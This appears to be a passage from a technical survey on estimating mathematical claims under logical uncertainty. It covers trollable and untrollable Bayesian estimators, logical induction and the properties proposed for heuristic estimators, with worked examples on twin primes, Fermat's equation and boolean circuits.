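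Demski also hoped that a successful troll might need more computing power than its target, but soon found that a very simple troll is enough. Against the estimator described above, the troll can list all theorems t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on in any order, and show "if x then t₁", "if x then t₂", and so on. After n steps, the odds of x are P(x and t₁ and ... and tₙ) / P(not x). Suppose the numerator levelled off at some L above 0. Once it fell below 1.5L, every theorem would have a probability of at least 2/3 given x and the theorems already used, and every refutable sentence would have at most 1/3. A program could then again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the numerator goes to 0, and so does P(x).

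A short program can produce such a list. The estimate for x would still go to 0 even if the estimator had far more computing power than the troll and an exact copy of the troll's program. This happens even if x is a theorem, as long as the troll never shows x directly.

### Eisenstat's estimator

Sam Eisenstat found a way around the result, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. It modifies Demski's earlier prior, the one that builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the random sequence as a model of the order in which somebody announces true sentences:

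1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by truth tables alone.
3. Let P(x) be the chance that x appears somewhere in the sequence.
4. When the announcer reveals s as the nth sentence, condition on "the nth sentence is s".

Because step 2 uses only truth tables, a program can compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy, though perhaps very slowly.

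Step 4 limits the troll. As long as the announcements so far don't settle x by truth tables, x could be the next draw, with probability at least μ(x), so P(x) can't fall below μ(x) however many implications the troll adds. Similarly, "not x" could be the next draw, so P(x) can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). The troll's implications still have some effect within these bounds. Once the announcer has revealed "if x then t", drawing "not t" would force "not x", so each such implication adds another way for x to turn out false.

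The estimates also converge. A reader's version of the proof, in the comments, is easier to follow. Suppose μ(x) = 0.01, and choose a finite list of sentences that includes x and has a total probability of 0.9999 under μ. In repeated draws, x comes up before any sentence outside the list with probability at least 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001), or about 99 percent. When x comes up, the process accepts it unless earlier sentences have already ruled it out. So with about 99 percent probability, the sentences on the list alone determine whether x is accepted.

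The sentences on the list can be made true or false in only finitely many ways, and announcements can only rule some of these out. After some stage they rule out no more, and from then on announcements can change P(x) by at most about one percentage point, unless they settle x. A longer list makes this bound smaller, so P(x) converges. The limit depends on which sentences the announcer eventually reveals, not on their order. If the announcer eventually reveals every theorem of arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent. As with other approximations to a coherent assignment, no program can compute how long to wait for P(x) to get close to its limit.

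A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the same material, pointed out that this gives most sentences little protection. The probabilities μ(x) add up to 1 over all sentences, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a floor above 0.01. For almost every sentence, the floor is so close to 0 and the ceiling so close to 1 that a troll can still move the estimate across nearly the whole range. The commenter found this especially awkward for infinite families of similar claims, such as the instances of a proof by induction, because μ must give a few of them more weight than the rest for no mathematical reason. Because the estimate converges, large swings eventually stop, but this may happen only after people no longer care about the claim.

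Another comment calls the solution "a bit cheaty". The estimator always treats the next announcement as a fresh random draw from μ, even after a thousand in a row that count against x, so it can never learn that somebody is choosing the sentences.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) tries to let the estimator learn more from what it sees. Appel's version also draws random programs, each of which accepts or rejects sequences of sentences within a time limit. One program might reject any sequence that denies the output of some trusted computer. The estimator drops programs that reject the announcements so far, and lets the remaining ones influence which sentence comes next. It could learn this way to trust a source after seeing it get many answers right. But Appel found that some programs can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The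 estimator would then be almost certain that a program that had accepted every announcement so far would eventually reject one. Appel gave only informal arguments for most of the properties he hoped the estimator would have.

### Valid arguments can make an estimate worse

So far the troll has relied on a gap between what is provable and what a program can recognise, but selected evidence can also mislead an estimator about simple sums. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) lists several properties that a heuristic estimator should have. It deliberately leaves out monotonic improvement, the rule that an additional valid argument never moves an estimate further from the truth.

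Their example is a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1. With no information, the estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error. The update was still reasonable, because if all eight combinations are equally likely, learning A reduces the average squared error from 3 to 2.

A person who chooses which proofs to reveal can mislead the estimator systematically. Suppose 100 such terms, 55 of them +1 and 45 of them −1, have a true sum of 10. Revealing only the 45 negative terms moves the estimate from 0 to −45, even though every proof is correct. As the number of terms grows, the possible error grows faster than the ordinary uncertainty. For a million terms with random signs, the sum typically lies within a thousand or two of zero, but revealing only the positive terms would move the estimate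 to about 500,000. The estimate becomes reliable only once the estimator has computed a large share of the terms.

Infinite sums are worse. Consider

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + ...

where s lies between 1/2 and 1 and each f(n) is +1 or −1, with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like coin flips, the sum is finite with probability 1. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. However many terms the estimator has already seen, a troll can find enough new positive terms to push the estimate as high as they like, or enough negative ones to push it as low as they like.

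It might seem that hearing from both sides would fix this. Christiano and colleagues give a case where it doesn't. Let f(n) be 2 for a random third of the numbers and −1 for the rest, so that it still averages 0. Two people take turns revealing one term each, one arguing for a high total and the other for a low one. The kth number with f(n) = 2 is near 3k, and the kth with f(n) = −1 is near 1.5k, so the kth pair of turns adds about

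2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(1.5k)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ.

This is positive because s is below 1, and its sum over all k is infinite, so the estimate grows without limit although the true total is finite. The person arguing for a high total wins because their facts are bigger and each fact takes one turn, whatever its size. This is relevant to proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

Knowing firm bounds on the answer doesn't help either. Take the same kind of sum with random signs and s = 2/3, and let X be its total cut off at −1 and 1, so that a total of 5 counts as 1. The terms the estimator hasn't seen have a combined standard deviation of at most about 1.9. If a troll reveals terms that add up to less than −100, the estimator should be nearly certain that the rest won't bring the total above −1, and should put X close to −1. The troll can then reveal enough positive terms to bring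 the running total above 100, which moves the estimate close to 1. The troll can keep alternating like this forever, whatever X really is.

These examples also matter for trained models. A trained model need not be propositionally coherent or update by exact conditioning, so the halving theorem may not apply to it. But an estimator with neither property can still be misled about a sum if it adds up the terms it has seen and guesses zero for the others, which is sensible when nobody has selected the terms it is shown.

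Christiano and colleagues think that estimates fail to converge only for "poorly behaved" quantities like these series. For well-behaved ones, such as the number of twin primes below a large number, they hope for an estimator that stays near the right answer after seeing a good argument, even if someone then adds misleading ones. They have no proof of this, and they acknowledge that if subtler cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, it would cast doubt on the whole project.

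### Taking the selection into account

*Filtered evidence* is the Alignment Forum's term for evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. People often handle it sensibly. A juror, for example, expects a prosecutor's list of facts to be damaging, and asks whether a prosecutor could have made an equally damaging list against an innocent person. Similarly, an estimator that knows somebody chose an argument to make its estimate as high as possible can take into account that they found nothing stronger. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator cannot reason this way if it receives the arguments without any information about where they came from.

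Demski showed in 2020 that there is a limit to how well a computable estimator can allow for the way the theorems were chosen. Suppose a coherent listener believes that a speaker is honest, so that P(s) = 1 given that the speaker claims s. Suppose also that the listener can learn which list the speaker is reading from, and now gives a probability above 1/2 to a particular computable list of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Every theorem has a place on that list, so the listener must give a probability above 1/2 to the speaker claiming it there, and therefore to the theorem itself. Refutable sentences get less than 1/2, because their negations are theorems. If the listener were computable, a program could use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

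Some readers replied that this has little to do with honesty, because the hard part is working out everything the list contains. Demski partly agreed, and accepted that the argument is better seen as a limit on adding richer learning to Eisenstat's estimator. The argument doesn't rule out cruder models of a speaker. A listener could learn that a speaker mostly announces theorems that count against x, and discount them, without being able to predict every announcement.

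Logical induction avoids trolling by a different route, since its prices don't change by exact Bayesian conditioning. Each way out has its own price:

| Way out | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Give every theorem probability 1 from the start | Computability |
| Eisenstat's estimator | Conditioning on the theorem alone; learning how the announcer chooses |
| Logical induction | Exact Bayesian conditioning |
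| A proof search that treats x and "not x" evenly | Protection when theorems arrive in some other order |
| Heuristic estimates for well-behaved quantities only | Convergence for the other quantities |
| A model of how the speaker chooses | Either full trust in the speaker or the ability to learn any computable list |

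## What does logical induction keep, and what does it postpone?

Logical induction gives up exact Bayesian conditioning for estimates that converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues derive almost everything else from a single rule about betting. However, their theorems mostly describe how the estimates behave eventually, and reveal very little about them on any particular day.

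### The market

By day n, a deductive process has listed a finite set of theorems, Dₙ, and it never removes any. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. On each day n, the estimator assigns every sentence A a price Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, so the price acts as a probability.

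A trader is a program that computes each day which shares to buy and sell at that day's prices. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

A trader's shares are hard to value because many claims stay unsettled for a long time or forever. Garrabrant and colleagues value them separately in each plausible world. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Some plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi may be both a 7 and an 8 in one of them until the deductive process lists enough theorems to exclude that. Mercier and colleagues, who study fixed probability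 assignments rather than markets, suggest probabilities over such "impossible worlds" as a direction for future work.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth stays above some fixed floor in every plausible world on every day and, for any sum of money, there is a day and a plausible world in which the trader is worth more. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

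The logical induction criterion is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books, which any theorem priced below $1 violates. A logical inductor can price a theorem at 10 cents for a million days, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from such mistakes while risking only a limited loss.

### A claim and its negation

Suppose the market always prices A at 0.55 and "not A" at 0.35. Each day, a trader buys one share of each, getting the pair for $0.90. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so each pair is worth $1.

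| Day | Cash | Value of the shares | Net worth in every plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −900 | 1,000 | 100 |

The trader's net worth never drops below zero and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. The trader doesn't need to know what A means or whether anyone can prove it. If the prices added up to 0.9 for only fifty days, the trader would make $5, which would not count as exploitation.

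Other mistakes take longer to exploit. If the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader who buys a share a day appears to lose money at first, because the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds. Once the deductive process lists the theorem, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. The trader's greatest loss is finite, though it depends on how long the theorem took to appear.

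A trader can profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their algorithm works as follows:

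1. List all efficient traders, by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that misses its limit makes no trade that day.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b. Scale its trades down so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. Combine these budgeted traders into one supertrader, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
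4. Choose prices for day n at which the supertrader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Step 4 is possible because the supertrader's trades vary continuously with the prices. Adding to each price the number of shares the supertrader would buy at those prices (or subtracting the number it would sell), then cutting the result off at 0 and 1, turns one list of prices into another. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the supertrader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, none of which can make a profit. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to the fixed point.

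For example, suppose one trader orders 2 × (0.7 − p) shares of A at price p and another orders 0.4 − p shares, where a negative order means selling. With equal weights, their orders add up to 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2.

Over all days, the supertrader gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + ... = $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, its share of the supertrader's profits would grow without limit, while the other traders in the mixture could lose at most $2 in total. The supertrader would then gain more than $1, which contradicts that bound.

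Continuity also lets the market set prices for sentences about itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.5". If traders could buy χ at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price, no price would balance the orders. A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does nothing. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price of each day's sentence on that day converges to 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the price converges to 0.8.

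The paper gives no formula for the running time. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "underspecified", since it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices, and also "abysmal". For example, if the supertrader trades in 50 sentences and prices in whole cents are precise enough, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists to search in step 4, and the program may have to test each one against 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of truth values. Restricting the traders to, say, time n² would make the inductor faster but also, in the paper's word, "dumber". Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but whose basic idea of weighting many predictors by simplicity and past accuracy is common in machine learning.

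### What the prices eventually do

The proof of each theorem constructs a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. The first theorem is that, for every sentence A, the prices Pₙ(A) converge to a limit P∞(A). Suppose the price of A kept falling below 0.3 and rising above 0.7. A trader could then repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, earning at least 40 cents each time. It must never hold more than one share, because if it bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, its possible losses would have no limit.

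The limiting prices are fully coherent. If A is neither provable nor refutable, P∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't be 0, consider a trader that buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the price went to 0, the trader would own more and more shares, and since A is not refutable, there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1.

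This rules out certainty about some true universal claims, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent", whose probability does not converge to 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to 1 as n grows. For most practical purposes, this bounded claim is the one we would want to rely on.

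Logical inductors are also inductively coherent, so they learn patterns before they can check them. For any quickly computable sequence of theorems, the probability assigned to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, written Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For large n, by day n the inductor is nearly certain that the output for input n is one of the three, and its probabilities for the three outputs add up to nearly 1. The probabilities come to respect other linear relations in the same way. If exactly three of seven claims are true in every case, their probabilities add up to nearly 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

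When no efficient program can find a pattern in which claims are true, the market's prices approach the fraction that are true. Suppose each Aₙ is provable or refutable, and the fraction of truths is p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient program can select, even using the market's prices. Then Pₙ(Aₙ) → p. For example, the market's probability that an extremely distant digit of pi has a particular value approaches 1 in 10, assuming that no efficient method predicts these digits better.

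Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value Eₙ(X) of an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1 from the prices of claims such as "X > 0.3". For quickly computable sequences of quantities, this expected value is linear up to an error that goes to 0 as n grows.

### Calibration needs feedback

The calibration theorem concerns a quickly computable sequence of claims, each provable or refutable. Take the days on which Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between, say, 0.7 and 0.8, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the fraction of true claims among them settles down, it settles between 0.7 and 0.8. (The exact statement gives days near the edges of the range partial weight.)

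Calibration is easy to fake, since an estimator could put some certain truths at 80 percent to make up for falsehoods there. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a result about bias. Let yᵢ be 1 if Aᵢ is true and 0 if not. The average error

(1/N) × Σ (Pᵢ(Aᵢ) − yᵢ)

comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again as N grows, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The same holds for the average over any infinite selection of the claims that an efficient program can make with the help of the market's prices.

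The paper's example of an average that doesn't converge has claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster is tied to a very distant digit of pi, and all its claims are true if that digit is even and false otherwise. An estimator that can't predict these digits should give every claim a probability of 0.5. Each new cluster makes up about 90 percent of all the claims so far, so after a true cluster at least 90 percent of the claims given 0.5 have turned out true, and after a false one at most about 10 percent have. The estimator looks badly calibrated nearly all the time, even though it gave the probabilities it should have.

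The average error is guaranteed to converge to 0 if the selected claims are far enough apart that a program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due. This condition is reasonable for a stream of medium-sized computations, but not for famous conjectures, which may take decades to settle or never be settled.

### Self-trust

A logical inductor can price claims about its own future prices. Let "later" be some future day that a program can work out from n without taking too long. For a quickly computable sequence of claims,

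Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ(P_later(Aₙ)) → 0.

So in the long run, the market's probability for a claim won't be 0.4 while its estimate of next month's probability is 0.6. This is a version of iterated estimation, the rule that an estimator's present estimate equals its estimate of its own better-informed estimate.

Self-trust is a stronger property. Roughly,

Eₙ(Aₙ, given that P_later(Aₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that goes to 0". If the market prices a claim at 0.3 today, its price conditional on a later price above 0.95 is still about 0.95 or more. In effect, it assumes that its later price would be that high only for a good reason.

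The exact theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a smooth weighting, because the theorem is false with the sharp condition. Let Aₙ be the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, Aₙ is false, and a logical inductor learns this. The smooth weighting lets the inductor trust its later prices in general without trusting them on sentences constructed to make them wrong.

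### What the criterion leaves to later

None of these theorems constrains the prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days. For example, someone could set every price on day 23 to zero without violating the criterion.

The algorithm in "Logical Induction" is incoherent every day. It gives a price of 0 to any sentence that the supertrader isn't trading, so on any given day all but finitely many claims have a price of 0, and so do their negations. Early on, conditional probabilities calculated by dividing prices can also exceed 1. If the price of "A and B" on day 17 is 0.12 and the price of B is 0.01, the ratio is 12, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200 percent. The formal definition therefore caps the result at 1.

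The construction does imply a deadline for relations that a truth table can show. The supertrader gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2 in total, so the kth trader, if it never risks a loss, can earn at most 3 × 2ᵏ dollars. Suppose this trader buys 2ⁿ shares each of A and "not A" on day n if their prices add up to 0.9 or less, and smoothly reduces its purchases above that. One such day would earn it at least 0.1 × 2ⁿ dollars. From day k + 5 on, that is more than it can ever earn, so the two prices must add up to more than 0.9.

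The difficulty is that k can be very large. If the algorithm lists programs in order of length, a 1,000-bit trader may come near position 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But a designer can choose the order. If a trader that checks a chosen family of simple relations came first, those relations would be enforced within a few of the algorithm's days, though each day might take an impossible amount of computing.

No reordering helps with theorems. As with other approximations to a coherent assignment, no program can compute how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this even for the narrower question of when the prices of theorems will get close to 1.

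The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on, so someone who needs one particular answer can't direct its computation to that question. Its prices come without explanations, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their shorter 2017 paper that the way the prices update is "not very transparent".

### Why the order of proofs doesn't matter for convergence

The trader in the convergence proof buys A when its price is low and sells when it is high, so it profits whether A is true or false and whatever the deductive process has listed. The proof therefore works for any order of theorems, even one chosen by a troll who looks at the prices before picking the next theorem, because the algorithm needs only the theorems listed so far to set each day's prices.

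The trollable estimators started from one fixed set of probabilities, and conditioning on "if x then t" removed all the probability they gave to "x and not t". A logical inductor has no rule for how far the price of x must move when such a theorem appears. The price may fall, but traders can buy x when it becomes cheap, and its limiting price stays above 0 unless x is refutable.

A logical inductor still allows a form of conditioning. Dividing each day's price for "A and B" by that day's price for B, and capping the result at 1, gives a logical inductor for the original theory with B as an extra axiom. This also works with a quickly computable list of extra axioms that grows by one each day. These conditional prices converge, unlike those of the trolled estimator, because the underlying prices are revised every day.

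A troll can still push a price a long way for a long time, and the criterion sets no limit on how many times the price swings before it settles. The order of the theorems may also affect the final price of an undecidable claim, which can't happen with Eisenstat's estimator.

### Learning which arguments to trust

Christiano, Neyman and Xu object that a logical inductor comes to rely on heuristic arguments only through their track record. A trader that prices claims by some heuristic gains influence if its past bets made money. The criterion includes no test of the argument itself, so a good new kind of argument starts with no more influence than a bad one of the same complexity.

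One reply is that people came to trust heuristic arguments in the same way. Gauss guessed the density of the primes from tables about a century before anyone proved the prime number theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly compare their market to G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe others he couldn't yet check.

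The reply explains where trust in a method can come from, but it doesn't remove the practical objection. Hardy needed only a modest number of confirmed formulas, whereas the theorems about logical inductors give no useful bound on how many an inductor needs. Hardy could also read a formula and judge whether it was plausible. Someone with a single heuristic argument about a single quantity wants to know what that argument supports now, and a logical inductor offers no separate way to find out.

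### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a theory of how a limited reasoner should act. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as whether to take a sure payment or a ticket that pays out if a remote digit of pi is a 7. Hypotheses are efficiently computable rules that select options and predict their rewards. Roughly, a rational agent in the paper's sense tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones that deliver at least the reward they predict.

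Such an agent learns to value a ticket on an unpredictable digit at its average payout, as a logical inductor would. The theory also covers games in which the other players reason about the agent, where assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions. Its guarantees again concern the long run.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers a similar use for logical inductors themselves, in programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When its search is limited, FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't. If A is the sentence "the opponent cooperates", the price Pₙ(A) gives such a program a degree of confidence that it can revise while the search continues. But a decision with a deadline would depend on the price on one particular day, which the criterion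 doesn't constrain.

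## What should an estimator that weighs heuristic arguments satisfy?

A logical inductor relies on a kind of argument only after bets based on it have paid off. The heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 would instead work like a proof checker, except that it would always return a best guess, even with no arguments at all, rather than wait for a valid proof.

Like a proof checker, the estimator evaluates the arguments people give it and doesn't look for its own, so its output is only as good as those arguments. It accepts a set of arguments because a heuristic argument, unlike a valid proof, doesn't settle a question. If one person gives a reason to raise an estimate and another gives a reason to lower it, the estimator has to combine the two.

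*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no arguments, the estimator assigns each of the twenty digits 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 moves it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

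### The six properties

Write G(X | Π) for the estimate of a quantity X given a set of arguments Π. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for six properties:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for every fixed number c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π) for all numbers a and b.
- Respect for proofs: one can turn any proof that X ≥ 0 into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
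- Independence of irrelevant arguments: if π has no bearing on X, then G(X | Π, π) = G(X | Π).
- Invariance to repetition and order: if two lists π₁, ..., πₙ and ρ₁, ..., ρₘ contain the same arguments, then G(X | π₁, ..., πₙ) = G(X | ρ₁, ..., ρₘ).
- Presumption of independence: if nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

Constants, linearity and invariance are formal requirements, and so is respect for proofs once a proof system is chosen. Independence of irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to a quantity or when it suggests that two quantities are related. This is awkward because in practice heuristic estimates rely mostly on the presumption of independence.

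Together with linearity and correct estimates of constants, respect for proofs ensures that a proof that X lies between 2 and 3 keeps the estimate of X between 2 and 3, and that a proof that X = Y makes their estimates equal, whatever other arguments the estimator has. It doesn't require an estimate to satisfy every proven fact, and it shouldn't. If somebody proves that a probability is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, but nobody knows which, 1/2 is still a reasonable estimate, as Neyman notes in the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

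A bad estimator can easily satisfy some of these properties. For example, an estimator could accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and return the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to work out. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 0 or 1, so this estimator gives each of them 1/2. Exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. The estimates always lie within the proven bounds, but the estimator isn't linear. The presumption of independence would also give AB an estimate of 1/4 rather than 1/2.

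### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. For a random x up to N, "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" each have probability about 1/ln N. Calculating how often both are true is extremely hard, but the presumption of independence lets us multiply the two probabilities for a first guess of 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N pairs up to N.

Further arguments then correct this guess. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 on division by 3, and in the first case 3 divides x + 2. The chance that 3 doesn't divide x + 2 is therefore 1/2 instead of the usual 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of these factors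 over all odd primes is the twin prime constant, C₂ ≈ 0.660. The corrected estimate is

2C₂N/ln²N,

about 32 percent above the first guess.

Since the expected number of pairs grows without limit, treating the pairs as independent gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many. This doesn't make the claim certain, because the first calculation also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many prime pairs (x, x + 1), until someone notices that either x or x + 1 is always even. The estimate accounts for how much the count would vary if the primes were scattered at random, but not for a relationship that everyone has overlooked. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this, and don't require the estimates to be calibrated.

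They do think such arguments are widely available. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing one for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal definition, they could not check whether they were being too lenient.

### Fermat's equation

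Fermat proved that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If we set his proof aside and use heuristic arguments instead, we can see how successive arguments change an estimate.

For a fixed a and any b up to a, a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. Of the a⁴ whole numbers in that range, exactly a have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If these properties are independent, a random number in the range has both with probability about 0.19a²/a⁸. Since the range contains a⁴ numbers, the chance that at least one has both is about 0.19/a². Combining these chances over all a, with the count of fourth powers rounded down to a whole number, gives a 2.8 percent chance that the equation has a solution.

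| Argument added | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the presumption of independence | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| A smallest solution has no common factor | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

The case a = 6 made up about half a percentage point of the original estimate. The only fourth power in its range is 7⁴ = 2401, and 2401 − 6⁴ = 1105 falls between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1296, so no b works. The next argument is that if a and b share a factor, dividing the whole equation by it gives a smaller solution, so it is enough to check numbers that share no factor with a. On average, these make up 6/π², or about 61 percent, of the numbers.

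The last two arguments raise the estimate. Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ cluster near the bottom of the range, and fourth powers cluster there slightly too, which makes a coincidence 18 percent more likely. Remainders on division by 5 raise the estimate by another third. For example, if 5 divides a but not b, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1, as does every fourth power that 5 doesn't divide. Both arguments are valid, yet they move the estimate away from the truth. Checking more small cases quickly brings the estimate back down. After a modest number of checks, the estimated probability of a solution for any exponent above 3 is about 0.01 percent.

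For exponent 3, however, the same method estimates the probability of a solution as 1, because the expected number of solutions grows slowly but without limit. It is about 1 for a up to 100, 2 up to 10,000 and 3 up to a million. A search up to a million finds no solutions. The method gave that outcome a probability of about 5 percent, which is suspicious but not decisive. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a much larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

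Christiano, Neyman and Xu think reversals like this are unusual, and give an example where the simple method did better than Leonhard Euler. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

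Each argument about Fermat's equation adjusts the result of the one before. It is harder to combine two arguments that start from the same guess and lead to different answers. Suppose we want the total weight of all round trips through a network that visit every point once, where the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its links. An argument based on the links leaving each point halves the naive estimate, and another based on the links entering each point cuts it to a third. The presumption of independence suggests multiplying the two adjustments, which gives a sixth of the naive estimate. On many random networks, combining the arguments this way gave a better estimate than either argument alone, but where a few links were much heavier than the rest, the combined estimate was worse than the naive one. Both calculations involve picking links at random, and picking the same heavy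 link twice distorts both of them. Correcting for repeated links fixed the problem.

### A circuit with three inputs

Number theory is a difficult testing ground because it takes judgment to decide when many of its heuristic arguments apply. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest starting with boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that compute functions such as "and", "or" and "xor" (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random bits.

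Running the circuit on a thousand random inputs gives a reliable answer unless the probability is tiny. For example, SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns its input into 256 scrambled bits. Sampling has almost no chance of finding a 256-bit input that produces all zeros, even if one exists. But if each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has an independent 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. Sampling also doesn't reveal why a circuit behaves as it does, which is one of the main reasons for wanting heuristic arguments.

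The simplest heuristic method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be random bits, and consider the circuit

- L = (z₁ or z₂) and (z₁ xor z₃)
- R = (z₂ or z₃) and (z₁ xor z₃)
- output = L xor R.

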